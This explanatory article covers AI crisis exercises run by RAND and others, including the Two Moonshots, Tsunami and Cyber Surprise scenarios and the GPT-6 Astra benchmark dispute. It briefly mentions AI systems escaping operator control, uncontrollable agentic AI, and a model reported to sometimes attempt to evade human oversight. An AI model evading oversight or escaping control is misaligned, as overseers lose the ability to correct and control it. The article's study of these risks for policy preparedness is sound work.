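# Government, Think-Tank and Military Exercises on AGI and AI Crises

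## What these exercises are, who runs them and how a typical one works

In AI crisis exercises, officials, or experts playing officials, say how they would respond to a fictional emergency involving artificial intelligence. Think tanks, government agencies and armed forces run them. The emergencies include a company's sudden claim to have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), a confrontation between the United States and China over a new AI capability, a cyberattack by AI agents that nobody controls, and a pandemic that begins with an AI-generated virus. AGI means, roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, but researchers dispute the definition. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) note in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* that some definitions are based instead on how fast such a system could reach superhuman levels.

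Emergency planners were running exercises long before anyone applied them to AI. In the United States, they work from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) handbook, the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program Doctrine* (2020), which separates operations-based exercises, where crews and equipment move, from discussion-based ones, where people talk. According to FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions*, a full-scale operation usually needs a large site, close attention to logistics and safety checks on the props and special effects. A discussion needs only a room and an afternoon, which is probably a large part of the reason organisations rehearsing AI crises have mostly chosen discussions.

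A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which participants talk through their response to a fictional crisis. Hurley's *How to get your tabletop exercise started* gives the example of a ransomware attack on a company. The facilitator describes the attack, and each team explains, without using a computer, how it would respond.

A wargame adds opponents. In RAND's *Gaming and Public Policy* (2016), David Shlapak, co-director of the research organisation's gaming centre, wrote that a game has two or more sides whose goals partly conflict, a set of rules, and an invented environment that changes as the players interact. Events in a tabletop exercise are scripted, but in a wargame the players' decisions change what happens next, so somebody has to adjudicate, which means deciding the result of each move. RAND staged one game in which the United States, Japan and South Korea faced a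 dominant China and every side had autonomous weapons. The designers had speculated that robots might destroy only one another. Play escalated until people died, and "it was a different game after that", the wargame designer Yuna Wong said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020).

Governments use both kinds to train people, test plans and find out what is missing. Pentagon auditors, in *Audit Report* (1988), listed the uses of wargames as educating officers, refining war plans, evaluating weapons still in development, analysing strategy and estimating the people and supplies a campaign would need. CalHospitalPrepare, a preparedness programme for Californian hospitals, recommends tabletop exercises for assessing plans, policies and procedures. FEMA expects an after-action report (a written account of what the exercise showed and what should follow) and an improvement plan, and the organisation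 that took part then carries out the corrective actions.

That loop works because a hospital already has an evacuation plan to test and managers responsible for fixing it. Exercises on AGI mostly lack both. Players in the runs Smith and colleagues describe remarked that the United States had not done the thinking needed even to write a plan for their crisis. Organisers therefore use AGI exercises mainly to find gaps, and they share the results with anyone interested.

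### Who runs AI exercises

A large share of the public record on these exercises comes from RAND, a nonprofit based in Santa Monica, California. RAND has designed games since its early years, at first on nuclear deterrence and Cold War operations, and by the 1990s also on drug abuse and youth violence. In December 2023 it set up an initiative on the geopolitics of AGI. The initiative has since become a research centre, which runs the exercises described below.

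Several government bodies and think tanks have held AI exercises. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) rehearsed AI security incidents and produced a playbook, a plan for who does what in a given kind of emergency. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, and the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, have also held exercises. In Canada, the Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full-day exercise in spring 2025 with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. The exercise brought together people from government, universities and business, and led to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*.

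Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable models, do something similar in private. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* in October 2026 that they were planning for "day after" scenarios. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* quoted OpenAI as saying that its teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios" without treating any of them as inevitable. The US armed forces also run whole programmes of wargames, but very little of what happens in them becomes public.

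### RAND's Day After AGI format

A Day After AGI exercise lasts two hours, requires no preparation and involves ten to 16 participants and a facilitator. In the version that RAND's early reports describe, participants play the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group of the US National Security Council that prepares advice for the President. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who has called the meeting. The role-play is light. For example, whoever speaks for the Treasury represents its interests and responsibilities but need not imitate any past or present secretary. In some other groups, participants play no office and draw on their own experience.

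The crisis is set 12 to 18 months after the day of play. RAND chose a near date because AI improves quickly and it wanted to see what a crisis could look like soon. Players assume that politics, alliances and the weak points in the country's infrastructure are the same as today unless the scenario changes them.

The scenario has two stages, called turns. Each turn begins with a briefing and ends with the players' recommendations.

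In turn 1, a subject-matter expert briefs the players on intelligence reports and public information about the crisis and takes their questions. The facilitator then leads a discussion of what the United States should want from the situation, the options the players' fictional staffs have prepared, and where each option might lead. They finish by recommending a course of action to the President.

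By the start of turn 2, the crisis has usually worsened, though sometimes it has only changed in an unexpected way. The group gets a new briefing and discusses it, and the facilitator then asks the players to judge their earlier advice given what they now know. Some groups also "backcast", reasoning backwards from the disaster to what someone could have done beforehand to prevent or soften it.

RAND researchers developed the Day After method long before anyone applied it to AGI. Players in a Day After exercise face a crisis, see it develop, and consider what the government should have prepared. Smith and colleagues say the AGI exercises drew inspiration from this method, and refer readers to a chapter of *New Challenges, New Tools for Defense Decisionmaking*, a 2003 RAND volume edited by Stuart Johnson, Martin Libicki and Gregory Treverton.

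While the players talk, a dedicated notetaker writes, with three categories in mind:

- **Key issues** are the judgements on which the players' advice depended, such as who carried out an attack or whether a company's claim about its model is true.
- **Capabilities** are things the players wished the government had, for example the means to analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly.
- **Playbooks** are plans the players wanted to find already written.

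Notetakers record what players ask for outright and also what the discussion implies they would need. RAND then repeats the scenario with other groups, each playing being one run. Analysts who watched compare the notes from all the runs and write the after-action report. The method has changed somewhat as the notes have piled up. For the 26 games behind RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (2026), notetakers filled in a standard template, an AI tool inside RAND synthesised the findings, and RAND then reviewed the result for accuracy and completeness. (Infinite Potential is RAND's name for the platform on which it runs all these exercises.)

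RAND kept the sessions to two hours and required no preparation so that they would be easy to repeat with very different audiences. It wanted this breadth because nobody knows which parts of government AGI would affect.

### Why RAND starts from a crisis

In making RAND's case for the format, Smith and colleagues argue that the US government is unlikely to deal with AGI mainly by making policy in advance, because the effects could be so large and their form is so uncertain. They think policy is more likely to grow out of crises and specific incidents that require a response. If so, the useful preparation is contingency planning, which means working out which questions will come up, building the tools to answer them and drafting the plans.

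The exercises also assume that AGI is worth planning for. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd accept that it is uncertain when and how AGI might be built, but they treat AI that equals or exceeds human capabilities as technically credible. They write that a government that assumed otherwise would risk being "intellectually bankrupt the moment AGI arrives".

This second argument is easier to accept, since it requires only that planners give AGI some real probability. The forecast about crises is also plausible, but the exercises cannot test it because every session begins with the emergency under way. An early law or licensing rule that might have prevented the emergency comes up mainly in the backcasting, which only some groups do. Having many after-action reports about emergency response therefore doesn't mean that most good policy lies there.

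### Scale and money

Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios by October 2025, with more than 1,400 player hours. That works out at 13 or 14 players a run if each run lasted two hours. By August 2026, RAND's web page *"Day After" AGI Games* gave the total as "hundreds" of simulations. RAND has published no exact figure since Girven's.

The after-action reports cover a smaller number:

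- Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, began the series with six runs, and Smith and colleagues followed with four.
- Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, had ten runs and 119 participants.
- RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* draws on seven games, and RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* on 17.
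- RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* draws on 26, as does the report on economic and societal impacts.

These seven reports cover at most 96 games, and probably fewer, because both 26-game reports draw on a scenario about business and civil society, so some sessions may be counted twice. Other reports in the series add to the total, but if "hundreds" is right, RAND has probably run many sessions that no published report describes.

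RAND pays for its exercises partly from operating income and partly from philanthropy. For the Robot Insurgency exercises, Smith and colleagues name eight donors and grant advisers: Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Jaan Tallinn, Founders Pledge, Longview, Ergo Impact, DALHAP Investments and the foundation Charlottes och Fredriks Stiftelse. The later report on loss of control gives nearly the same list, but omits Tallinn and uses Open Philanthropy's new name, Coefficient Giving. RAND paid for the societal-warfare and economic reports from its own resources, which include unrestricted gifts and its investment fund. It states that donors have no influence over findings or recommendations. However, several of these donors also support work on catastrophic risks from AI, and a reader may reasonably suspect that their interests affect which crises get an exercise, even if they don't affect the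 findings.

### Limits as evidence

RAND first invited players from offices that had significant dealings with AI policy, then from national security agencies whose duties AGI might affect. It then added people recommended by earlier invitees or its own AI experts, and policymakers who had shown an interest in AI. This pool probably leans towards people who already take the subject seriously. It also contains fewer officials than the cabinet setting suggests. Across the four Robot Insurgency runs, 17 of the 50 players were current or former government principals or staff, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. One run consisted entirely of current and former officials, while another had only one among its 12 players, nine of whom were junior analysts. In the societal-warfare games, the players representing the Principals Committee included law students and academics. Such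 groups may give sensible advice, but it is weak evidence of what a real cabinet would do.

They also all play through one scripted story. RAND calls these events both exercises and games, but by the definitions above they are tabletop exercises. Turn 2 is the same whatever the group recommended in turn 1. All the players represent the American side, so a group can propose a bold move against China without facing a Chinese response. War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, published a critique of Pentagon gaming that counts adjudicated wargames among the best practices, ahead of tabletop exercises without adjudication. It also recommends a series of games over a single event. RAND's format falls short on adjudication but does well on running games as a series.

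The script can also influence the findings. In the Robot Insurgency scenario, the turn 1 briefing omits the attacker's identity. Players in all four runs then called for better attribution (establishing who or what caused an attack), which was a predictable response to that briefing. Repeating a scenario with new players reduces the influence of any one group's quirks, but it doesn't correct a bias in the scenario, because every group plays the same one.

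Players also have little time to speak. In a two-hour game with 13 players, each gets about nine minutes, before subtracting the briefings. The format, as RAND describes it, includes no budget, so players can ask for a new capability without giving up another. The four Robot Insurgency runs produced seven key issues, seven capabilities and five playbooks. Smith and colleagues pick out a few as priorities, but nobody in the room had to say how valuable any of them was.

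Analysts decide which remarks amount to a key issue, and notetakers have a lot of discretion because they are briefed to record implied needs. The reports often specify whether a point came up in one run, in two or in all of them, but within a run they are usually no more precise than "many participants". The runs are also not strict repeats, because the team made small changes to the scenario and the options as it went along.

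Finally, RAND does not compare its players with similar people who spent the same two hours reading a briefing or writing memos, so its reports can't show that playing improves anyone's judgement. They also can't show that a capability players wanted would have helped them. To help test this, Smith and colleagues suggest rerunning the scenario with fast attribution or better-protected infrastructure and seeing what changes. Such comparisons would make the evidence considerably stronger. The researchers also propose giving players a finished playbook to criticise.

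RAND responds to most of these complaints by saying that critics mistake the purpose of the exercises. Girven describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness", and Smith and colleagues defend gaming as a way to explore a problem when nobody yet knows which factors matter or how they connect. Wong argues more generally that a good game raises questions and leads to insights that the players had not thought of. On this view a biased sample does less harm, because even if only one former official notices a gap, someone can check whether it exists.

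This defence seems right for questions and gaps, but it is weaker for some of RAND's other uses of the material. Girven also calls the sessions a "growing empirical base for understanding the human side of AGI policy", but a claim about how people behave would need controls that the format lacks. The economic report draws on what players said to recommend emergency fiscal tools and pilots of universal basic income, but players' worries can't establish that either would work. Becca Wasser, who headed the gaming lab at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave the Pentagon advice that also fits here, which was always to pair game results with additional research (Gordon, 2023, *Pentagon Needs to Do Better Job of Tracking Wargames, Report Finds*).

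### What stays out of public view

The published exercises are unrepresentative of those that are run, and only a very small share of military ones are published. Managers of the US Joint Staff's wargame programmes, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, say that most game results are classified. The public may hear of a secret game only through a few words of testimony. For example, in April 2018 the head of US Transportation Command told Congress that a wargame had revealed critical vulnerabilities and had changed how the command planned for losses and cyberattack, but the public learned almost nothing about how the game went.

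The Pentagon keeps a central repository of reports, methods and data from completed games, but Defense One (2018) describes it as a service for the department's own personnel. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found barriers to accessing wargame data even within the department, and found that organisations did not share information about upcoming games. Some reports are public, including those by navy wargamers on the U.S. Naval War College's *Game Reports* page. All this concerns wargames in general, and there is no obvious reason to expect more openness about those that involve AI.

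Even in unclassified exercises, organisers often promise that nobody will attribute remarks to a named participant, so that serving officials can speak freely. The promise probably improves the discussion, but it leaves readers with less information. Smith and colleagues thank their players without naming them and sort them into four broad categories, so outsiders can't tell whether a proposal came from a former deputy secretary or a junior analyst.

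The organisers also write the reports. At RAND, the same team writes the scenario, chooses the participants, takes the notes and draws the conclusions. Smith et al. thank two peer reviewers, both of whom were colleagues. RAND discloses its funders, its method and the make-up of its groups, which is more than AI companies have disclosed about their own rehearsals. But it publishes the analysts' summary without a transcript, so readers cannot check the findings against what participants said.

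## RAND's Two Moonshots and Tsunami: a race to AGI and a company that claims to have built it

Two Moonshots was the first Day After AGI exercise that RAND wrote up, in an after-action report dated 14 October 2025. In the exercise, the United States and China are racing to build AGI. Players advise the President twice, first when China appears to be speeding up and again when an American company says it has already built AGI.

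In turn 1, the players receive reports from the US intelligence community that the Chinese Communist Party has decided on a US$200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. Spies could find out whether the party has made this decision, but not whether that much money can produce AGI in a year, which is a technical question. Predd and colleagues note that players had to judge technical claims that were only implicit in China's timetable. Girven, summarising the same scenario, writes that China announces the programme. That would be a somewhat different crisis, because a government may announce a deadline to impress or deter others, but has less reason to bluff in a secret plan.

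In turn 2, a leading US AI company has crossed a performance threshold that it claims represents AGI, and it asks for direct government support. This time the technical claim is explicit, but the company stands to gain if officials believe it. Players have to work out whether the model performed as described. Even if it did, they still have to decide whether that performance amounts to AGI, and whether AGI in that sense would change anything for national security.

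Every group heard about China first, which may have affected how it saw the company. People who have just spent an hour on a Chinese crash programme probably tend to treat an American breakthrough as an asset in a race. If they had heard the company's claim on its own, they might have spent longer discussing whether the model was safe. RAND could test this by reversing the order for a few groups.

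### What divided the players

Much of the disagreement began with the meaning of AGI. RAND itself has used more than one definition. *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes AGI as AI with capabilities equivalent to those of humans "across most, if not all, domains". *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* uses a working definition that covers systems that match or exceed humans at most economically useful cognitive work, and the researchers consider it plausible that such systems will emerge between 2030 and 2040 or even earlier. A model could meet the European definition by doing office work well, even if it could not design weapons. Someone picturing that model may expect its effects to spread through the economy over years, while someone picturing a system that rapidly makes itself superhuman may think the government has weeks. Predd and colleagues found that players'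 estimates of the time available depended on how they defined the technology.

Players also debated how the United States would be harmed if China reached AGI before an American firm did. That depended mainly on whether the leader's advantage would last. It could last if the first system helped its owner build the next one faster than anyone else could catch up, or disable a rival's programme. It would fade if competitors could steal the model, copy it or find the same methods within a few months. Nobody in the room could know which was more likely, and players wanted the government to be able to assess this quickly.

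Some options might have helped American AI development while undermining strategic and crisis stability (roughly, each side's confidence that the other has no reason to strike first). Predd and colleagues report that a player's judgement about the first-mover advantage influenced how seriously that player considered such options.

The players who favoured speeding up American work debated what was holding companies back. They often advocated capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they saw opportunities to give AI developers access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. Officials could in principle share a dataset within weeks, but a company that gets permission for a power station still has to build it, and would probably finish well after a 12-month race had ended. Energy reform is therefore a weak response to the crisis in turn 1, though it may be a good idea for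 other reasons.

Other players worried more about what AGI might do to humanity than about falling behind. They were willing to give up some absolute advantage over China to reach an entente, an understanding between rivals that stops short of an alliance. Those more worried about falling behind recommended countering China's progress or accelerating America's.

The argument for the aggressive response can be set out as a short chain:

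1. Whoever builds AGI first gains a lasting advantage.
2. The United States therefore has very little time to act.
3. The government's usual processes are too slow, so the President should cut them short.
4. The government should help American developers and hinder Chinese ones, even at some risk to stability.

If only the first premise changes, so that a rival can catch up within months, coming second is damaging but survivable. There is then time for the usual review, and a step that might provoke China is much harder to justify. If the first premise holds but people may lose control of an AGI built in a hurry, the race itself becomes the danger, and an entente looks better even if the United States loses its lead as a result. Predd and colleagues observed players citing safety as a reason for an entente and first-mover advantage as a reason for haste. The case in which a rival catches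 up within months is an inference from the weight they say players put on that advantage.

The aggressive chain has a weakness at its third step. The usual processes are slow partly because they give officials time to question what they have been told. A President who skips them in the belief that AGI has arrived loses a chance to check whether it has.

The premises also may not have produced the recommendations. A player who arrived wanting to confront China could have adopted whichever view of AGI supported that, and it is hard to tell from notes on a discussion which came first. RAND could test this by briefing half the groups that the lead will last and the other half that it will fade, then comparing their advice.

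### Five problems that pull against each other

A paper from earlier in 2025 helps to explain why no recommendation satisfied everyone. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre and Predd list what a government would have to worry about:

- **Wonder weapons:** the first country to build AGI might use it to gain a sudden and decisive military advantage.
- **Systemic shifts in power:** AGI might change the balance between countries more gradually, for example through economic growth.
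- **Non-experts with weapons of mass destruction:** a capable model might guide someone without training through the steps of making one.
- **Artificial entities with agency:** an AI system might act independently, and people might be unable to control it.
- **Instability:** the race for AGI might itself make war more likely, even if nobody succeeds in building it.

Mitre told RAND in an interview that a sensible strategy should not "over-optimize for any one" of the five. He gave the example of calls for an American effort modeled on the Manhattan Project. Such an effort makes sense if the aim is an American lead, but it might spur China to race too and increase instability. A moratorium until researchers are certain they can control AGI would address the risk of a rogue system, but it might let China or another country race ahead and perhaps turn the technology into a weapon.

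The players' positions fit this list fairly well. Those who stressed the first-mover advantage were mainly worried about wonder weapons and shifts in power, while those who wanted an entente were mainly worried about loss of control. But Predd co-wrote the paper and is the first named author of the after-action report, so the analysts who sorted the players' remarks already had these categories in mind, which weakens the fit as evidence for the list.

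Researchers at RAND have tried to capture the racing part of the problem in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper from June 2026, the starting point is the prisoner's dilemma. The United States and China would have the highest economic growth if both cooperated, yet the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. A table with invented scores, the American one first, illustrates how that can happen:

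| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **US cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US sabotages** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China cooperates, the United States gets a payoff of 4 from sabotage and 3 from cooperation. If China sabotages, the United States gets 1 from sabotage and 0 from cooperation. Sabotage is better for the United States either way, and the same is true for China, so they end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

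The paper then adds repeated rounds, wonder weapons and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. The invented scores also show why the players were right to care so much about whether a lead would last. Suppose the two countries play many rounds, and each values the next round at *d* times the present one, where *d* is between 0 and 1. Permanent cooperation is worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + …, or 3/(1 − *d*). A country that sabotages gets 4 once and then, after its rival retaliates, 1 in every later round, which is worth 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Cooperation is at least as good whenever *d* is one third or more, so two governments that care moderately about the future can restrain each other by threatening to retaliate.

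But suppose sabotage at the right moment wins the race for good. The winner then gets 4 in every round, or 4/(1 − *d*), which is more than cooperation is worth at any value of *d*. The threat of retaliation no longer works because the loser can't carry it out. A player who believes in a permanent first-mover advantage therefore has little interest in an entente.

The risk that AGI harms its own builder also changes each country's incentives. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* examines how perceived risk and the benefit of moving first together determine whether a country accelerates. Suppose this risk reduces the score in the table for sabotaging a cooperative rival from 4 to 2. Each country now prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to cooperate (3 against 2), but still prefers sabotage if it expects sabotage (1 against 0). Mutual cooperation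 and mutual sabotage are then both stable. Which one the countries reach depends on what each believes about the other, so a reliable way to check each other's AI programmes would be very valuable.

These models assume that each country knows the scores. Players in Two Moonshots did not know them, and much of their discussion was about what they might be.

Specialists haven't settled the matter either. RAND and Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned papers for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that include arguments for and against racing. Since then, some RAND researchers have looked for policies that would make sense whoever is right. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient and developing defences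 against an adversary's AI-enabled military capabilities, rather than trying to win the race or slow it. They want the United States to avoid disaster on the way to AGI and keep its options open. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that people will benefit from AI only if there is an arrangement for living alongside it in which humans retain meaningful agency, and enough stability among competing states to build that arrangement.

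The Rideout approach suits a government that can't tell how long a lead would last. It would be less persuasive to a player who is sure that the first country to build AGI can overcome any defence, since that player would think riding it out is impossible.

### What the players wanted from government

Players wanted the government to have the staff and tools to understand frontier AI developments at home and abroad. Girven lists four things that came up across the six runs: credible technical verification, scalable frameworks for dealing with frontier AI developers, rapid analysis of AI threats, and the ability to act very quickly.

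To assess the Chinese programme in turn 1, analysts would need to estimate whether it had enough chips, electricity and researchers, and whether any known method could turn these into AGI within a year. To assess the American company's claim in turn 2, they would need access to the model and the expertise to design their own tests, because a company can choose the tests on which its model does best. Mitre suggested in his RAND interview that the government should give frontier models to its own operators, such as cyber specialists, who would learn the models' potential and limitations by experimenting. Staff who had worked with a company's models for a year would be much better prepared for turn 2 than staff who first used them on the day of the claim.

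The case for verification seems stronger than for anything else the players asked for, because people on every side of the argument need it. Those who want to accelerate need to know which company deserves the money, and those who want an entente need to know whether China is keeping to it. Verification also costs far less than a national programme to build AGI, and it stays useful if AGI turns out to be decades away.

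The players' other main request was for a framework for how the government and the companies would deal with each other, which could help them collaborate as the technology becomes more powerful. A company in turn 2 might want money, electricity or data. In return, the government might want access to the model, better security against theft, or a say in when the company releases it. If officials agree the terms before an emergency, they can refuse a bad bargain. Otherwise, they would be negotiating with a company that says the country has no time and that may be the only one with such a model.

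Some of what players offered the companies would also bring new risks. A developer that holds classified data becomes a more attractive target for foreign spies, and it still has its own commercial interests. Verifying a company's claim and its security before giving it such data would be sensible, but players who thought AGI brought a first-mover advantage were the least willing to wait.

### GPT-6 Astra and the claim of AGI in September 2026

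Less than a year after the report on Two Moonshots, something close to part of turn 2 happened. In September 2026 OpenAI began to release a model called GPT-6 Astra, and its results on a test called ARC-AGI-3 prompted claims that AGI had arrived. The test places a model in unfamiliar, game-like environments whose rules it must work out for itself. The ARC Prize Foundation, which is independent of OpenAI, created and runs the test.

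ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model can retain from one step to the next. With the Standard harness, which produced the lower score, Astra could carry forward notes it chose to keep. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also kept its internal reasoning between requests, and the software compressed long conversations, so Astra could reuse earlier work. The higher score also cost less, at $19,000 compared with $26,000.

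Many reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, even though the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed this out and admitted that TNW, a technology news site, had published the misleading comparison itself. With the Standard harness, which Sol had used, Astra scored 62.7%, still about eight times Sol's score.

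OpenAI and ARC Prize had already argued about harnesses. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had run Sol with settings that preserved its reasoning and summarised older material, and had used the result to claim that Sol beat a rival model, Claude Opus 5. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the technical set-up along with the model. ARC Prize replied that a standardised approach, without settings specific to one provider, keeps comparisons fair. Both positions are reasonable. The Standard figure is the better guide for an official who wants to know how much the models have improved, while the figure that includes the tools around the model is more useful for judging what a customer or an attacker could do with Astra today.

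The foundation said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". But Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, which the foundation's Greg Kamradt described in OpenAI's launch post as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". Matching people on a set of puzzles, or on any other single benchmark, could not establish that a model matches them across most domains, as RAND's Tsunami definition requires, or at most economically useful work, as its European definition requires.

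The episode was easier to handle than turn 2. OpenAI was launching a product, whereas the fictional company was asking the government for support, so no President had to accept or reject the claim that week. An outside body had also designed and run the test, and TNW's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* rightly called the result third-party verification of a genuine jump. Even so, a misleading comparison spread widely, and correcting it took someone who knew what a harness was. A cabinet that relied on news coverage could easily have based its decision on the wrong number. This is good evidence for the players' view that the government needs its own technical staff.

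It is weaker evidence for organising plans around the arrival of AGI. ARC Prize's refusal to use the term did not make Astra any less capable, and TNW noted that OpenAI itself said in its launch material that the model still sometimes attempts to evade human oversight. At a January 2026 meeting held by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), a policy research organisation, members of Congress and outside experts broadly agreed that the concept of AGI is contested and that the risks don't depend on a single technological milestone. If they are right, officials in turn 2 could spend less time on whether the company's model is AGI and more on what it can do. Officials should still expect to encounter the term, since companies and newspapers will keep using it.

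### Tsunami

All the players in Two Moonshots are on the American side, so the game shows little about how other countries would react. RAND designed another game, Tsunami, to explore how developing and deploying AGI would affect relations between states. It published its paper on Tsunami six days after the Two Moonshots report.

In Tsunami, national leaders make decisions about developing AGI and integrating it into their societies while they face economic, military and cultural challenges. Tsunami continues well past the point where Two Moonshots stops. In that Day After exercise, the meeting ends soon after the company makes its claim. Leaders in Tsunami also have to manage AGI's effects at home, which can change how their countries deal with others. A government might win the race and then find that its own society can't cope with the result, a possibility that gets little attention when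 the crisis lasts for two meetings.

RAND draws lessons from Tsunami about how nations might behave while AGI is being developed and deployed, and about how to design a game on such a subject and apply it to policy. The lessons about design deserve as much attention as those about nations. Nobody can look up how much AGI would add to an economy or an army, or how quickly, the way designers of a conventional wargame can look up the range of a missile. The designers therefore have to supply these effects, either directly or through whoever judges the moves. Sensible players will race for AGI if the designers decide that it brings its first owner a large and lasting benefit, but the same players may well hold back if the benefit is slow and easy to copy.

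Tsunami would therefore be most informative if different groups played it under different assumptions about how long a lead in AGI lasts. Planners could then rely more on behaviour that appeared under every assumption than on behaviour that appeared under only one.

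## RAND's Cyber Surprise: China gains a sudden lead in AI for cyber operations

In Two Moonshots, players argued about how long a lead in AGI would last. Cyber Surprise raised a similar question about a narrower technology, a Chinese AI system that repairs software. George Hage and colleagues at RAND wrote the after-action report, and the newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* summarises the findings. Schrolle (2026) dates the report to 9 March 2026 in *SWP-WebMonitor Cybersicherheit und Digitalpolitik*, a German think tank's list of new work on digital policy. RAND held six sessions in 2025 with its own analysts, outside experts and, in some sessions, former senior national security officials. All of them played the Principals Committee. RAND usually has ten to 16 players a run, so between 60 and 96 people would have taken part.

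### LING MAO and the attacks a week later

The crisis begins when US intelligence learns that China has built LING MAO, a system that automates software engineering. It can analyse and write code, and repair vulnerabilities, the flaws that let an intruder in. As LING MAO comes into use, China fixes its systems at unprecedented speed, and the United States starts to lose its long-standing access to Chinese networks.

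At this point China has not attacked anyone. It has repaired its own computers, a clearly defensive step that American officials regularly urge companies to take. The repairs still alarm Washington because spies often rely on flaws that a network's owner hasn't noticed, so each repair may cut off a source of intelligence or a way to disrupt Chinese systems in a war. An AI system that is good at finding flaws in Chinese software could probably find them in American software too.

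Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications. Others cripple systems in Taiwan just before a major typhoon, threatening the island's communications and semiconductor production. Losing communications would also make Taiwan easier to blockade or invade, so American officials would have trouble treating this as an ordinary outage. The evidence points towards Beijing but is inconclusive. The Chinese state may have ordered the attacks, an AI system may have escaped its operators' control, or a third party may be exploiting the confusion.

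### The argument for acting before the access disappears

Many players favoured aggressive countermeasures, arguing for sabotaging LING MAO or using the remaining access before China closed it. Others raised the possibility of an intelligence operation to acquire the model.

The players' reasoning began with their access to Chinese networks, which shrank with every day of delay. Officials can usually postpone a risky operation, learn more and carry it out later, but here postponing it could mean giving it up. Players also feared that the balance of power was shifting permanently, and, as in Two Moonshots, a lasting disadvantage seemed to justify risks that a temporary one would not. Together, these beliefs let them justify acting at once despite the possibility of retaliation.

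Several players described the choice as "use-it-or-lose-it", a phrase used in nuclear strategy. A government that expects to lose its missiles in a surprise attack has a reason to fire them early, even if it would rather not fight.

Some invented numbers illustrate when this reasoning holds. Suppose a lasting Chinese lead would do the United States 100 units of harm, sabotage has a 50% chance of preventing it, and Chinese retaliation would do 20 units of harm whether or not the sabotage works. If officials think there is a 60% chance that the lead will last, acting now prevents an expected 30 units of harm (0.6 × 0.5 × 100). Subtracting 20 for retaliation leaves an expected net benefit of 10.

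Now suppose officials will know in a week whether the lead will last. If they wait, they can call off the operation if it won't. There is a 60% chance that it will, in which case the operation is worth 50 − 20, or 30, so waiting is worth 18 if their access is certain to survive the week. If the access survives with probability *a*, waiting is worth 18*a*, which is more than the 10 from acting now when *a* is above about 56%. If *a* is lower than that, officials should act now.

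But if they put the chance of a lasting lead at only 40%, acting now gains nothing on average (0.4 × 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 0). Waiting is then better even if the access will probably be gone in a week. "Use it or lose it" is therefore a sound argument for someone who is already fairly confident about what would be lost, but it is not a reason to be confident.

### Retaliation and the limits of what players knew

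Players had no reliable intelligence about what LING MAO could do, and they didn't know how far comparable American models had progressed. The second gap is more surprising and would be much easier to close, because the government can ask American companies for access to their models. A cabinet that knew an American company was three months from an equivalent system would have had much less reason to fear a permanent disadvantage. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) recommended that the government expand its pool of AI expertise and access, and strengthen critical infrastructure.

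Recent estimates also cast doubt on a permanent lead. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), discusses frontier models that already have remarkable cyber capabilities and reports that most assessments suggest China either has such capabilities already or will develop them in slightly less than a year. If the United States and China are that close, whichever leads is only months ahead. A rival could still do serious damage in that time, but the United States would have a good chance of catching up.

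Catching up would not by itself restore the access that China had already closed, though. The players seem to fear losing both particular routes into Chinese networks, which may be gone for good, and America's position in AI, where the lag is probably temporary. Sabotaging LING MAO might slow further repairs, but it wouldn't undo those already made.

It is also unclear how much a cyber advantage matters. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, finds that publicly known cyber operations have largely fallen short of strategic expectations, and identifies three characteristics that have confined most of them to tactical uses. He expects AI to change all three, though not equally. A player could reasonably argue that cyber operations will start to decide conflicts with LING MAO. The player would have to base that argument on the system's capabilities,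 which nobody in the room knew, because past operations offer little support for it.

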